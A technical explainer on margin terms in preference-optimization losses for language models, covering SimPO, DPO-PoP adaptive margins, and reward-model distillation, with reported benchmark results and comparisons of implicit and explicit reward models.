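SimPO, a 2024 method, drops the starting policy from the loss. Its implicit reward is the average log-probability per token, multiplied by β, and its loss includes a fixed margin term γ:

loss = −log σ( (β/|y_c|) · log π(y_c | x) − (β/|y_r|) · log π(y_r | x) − γ ),

where |y| is the length of a response in tokens. Here β only sets the scale of the scores. It is not the price of KL divergence, because nothing in the loss measures how far the policy has moved.

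*The Alignment Paradox* (2026) gives a typical γ of 0.5 to 1.4. As with any margin term in the pairwise loss, the push continues after the chosen response leads by γ/β in average log-probability, although the paper describes it as stopping there. Small score gaps can also correspond to large differences in probability. With β = 10, a value that worked well in some of the original SimPO experiments, a gap of 1 between two 200-token responses means that their total log-probabilities differ by 20 nats, so the policy is about 485 million times as likely to write the chosen one.

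*SimPO* (2024) reports consistently better results than existing methods and attributes them to both the length normalization and the margin. These results support using the two together to train good policies, but they do not measure exploitability.

### Preferences over preferences

A fixed margin requires the same extra gap on every pair. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues, 2025) instead sets the margin using annotators' judgments of which of two preferences is stronger. If A's lead over B is larger than C's lead over D, the implicit reward gap between C and D becomes the margin term for the pair A and B. The paper's method, DPO-PoP, treats this margin as a constant during each update because training could otherwise lower the loss by reversing the weaker preference.

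Without a limit, this margin made training unstable. As with Qin and colleagues' batch-average margin, the push on a pair may not weaken as the gaps widen. Chittepu and colleagues therefore clip the margin to a fixed range and compute it from a slowly updated copy of the policy.

They tested two ways of choosing the comparisons. Iterative sampling gives every preference an equal number of turns as the stronger one. Random sampling pairs preferences at random, so strong preferences take that role more often. The labels came from UltraFeedback's scores, and the policy was a Llama model with 3 billion parameters. The table gives the accuracy of the implicit reward on test pairs, the rate at which a larger reward model preferred the policy's answers to ordinary DPO's, and the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, all in percent:

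| Training | Pair accuracy | Wins against ordinary DPO | AlpacaEval 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 71.2 | – | 11.7 |
| Fixed margin of 1 | 71.2 | 54.9 | 11.7 |
| Margin from UltraFeedback scores | 71.9 | 61.3 | 12.4 |
| DPO-PoP, iterative sampling | 80.0 | 57.8 | 12.3 |
| DPO-PoP, random sampling | 71.1 | 62.4 | 14.2 |

Iterative sampling classified pairs far better than random sampling, but random sampling produced the better policy. Chittepu and colleagues found that the iterative version gained accuracy on weak preferences and lost it on strong ones. They suspect that it overfitted to noisy weak preferences, which made its writing worse.

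The advantage of random sampling persisted when GPT-4.1-mini judged the preferences in a smaller set of 5,000. The larger reward model scored answers from random sampling above ordinary DPO's 62.2% of the time, compared with 56.9% for margins from scores. The two methods' AlpacaEval results were too close to separate them. The experiments did not match the policies' KL divergence from the starting policy, so some of the improvement may come from moving further from it before quality peaks.

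### Matching a reward model's gaps

Reward-model distillation gives each pair a target from a separately trained reward model r. Fisch and colleagues minimize

(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) − β · log[π(y₁ | x) · π₀(y₂ | x) / (π(y₂ | x) · π₀(y₁ | x))])².

The loss trains the policy's implicit reward gap between two responses to match the reward model's gap, so training stops widening the gap at that point and narrows it if it overshoots. The pair needs no human label. IPO is the special case in which the reward is 1 for the winner and 0 for the loser.

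Fisch and colleagues prove that if the pairs cover all possible responses, the policy with the lowest loss is the KL-penalized optimum for r. The distilled policy then inherits the reward model's errors, and the scale of the scores matters as much as it does in KL-penalized training.

The experiment tested robustness to a bias in the labels. Fisch and colleagues trained an oracle reward model on human judgments of summaries, used it to relabel the pairs, and selected training sets of 30,000 pairs in which the longer summary won between 20% and 80% of the time. They then trained reward models and policies on each set and scored the policies with the oracle, which favors longer summaries.

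When the longer summary won at most half of the pairs, every distillation method beat DPO and IPO. The best one combined five reward models, trained on subsets with different length biases, with a penalty that keeps the policy near its starting point. When longer summaries usually won, distilling a single reward model worked best. Each method's settings, including β, were tuned, so these results compare the best policies each method produced and do not show how fast quality declines after the peak.

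On Anthropic's helpfulness data, to which the researchers added no bias, the benefit was small. The single-model version beat the starting policy in 65.6% of comparisons, and DPO did so in 64.2%. Compared directly against each other, each won 48.2%.

### How far this applies to separate reward models

The formulas for the best gap apply to any score trained with the same loss, whether implicit or explicit. A reward model trained with IPO's squared loss would also learn a gap of 0.50 for a 75% pair. But the developer would still choose β afterwards, so IPO's advantage of lower KL divergence at a given β would not carry over. SLiC's poor result fits the evidence on separate reward models, where Hong and colleagues found no consistent gain from the hinge loss.

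The causes of the decline also differ, because DPO's implicit reward changes with every update and no fixed score function rates new samples. Rafailov and colleagues argue that the difference is smaller than it looks. If one treats the policy's outputs as value estimates for each possible next token, training still depends on the estimated values of tokens absent from the data, and a low β makes those estimates more optimistic. They did not test this theoretical interpretation separately.

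Implicit reward models also generalize less well than explicit ones. Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, compared implicit and explicit models that fitted the training data about equally well. Across five test settings that differed from the training data, the implicit models' accuracy was 3% lower on average and up to 7% lower. A margin that helps or harms DPO may therefore affect an explicit reward model differently, even with the same loss and pairs.
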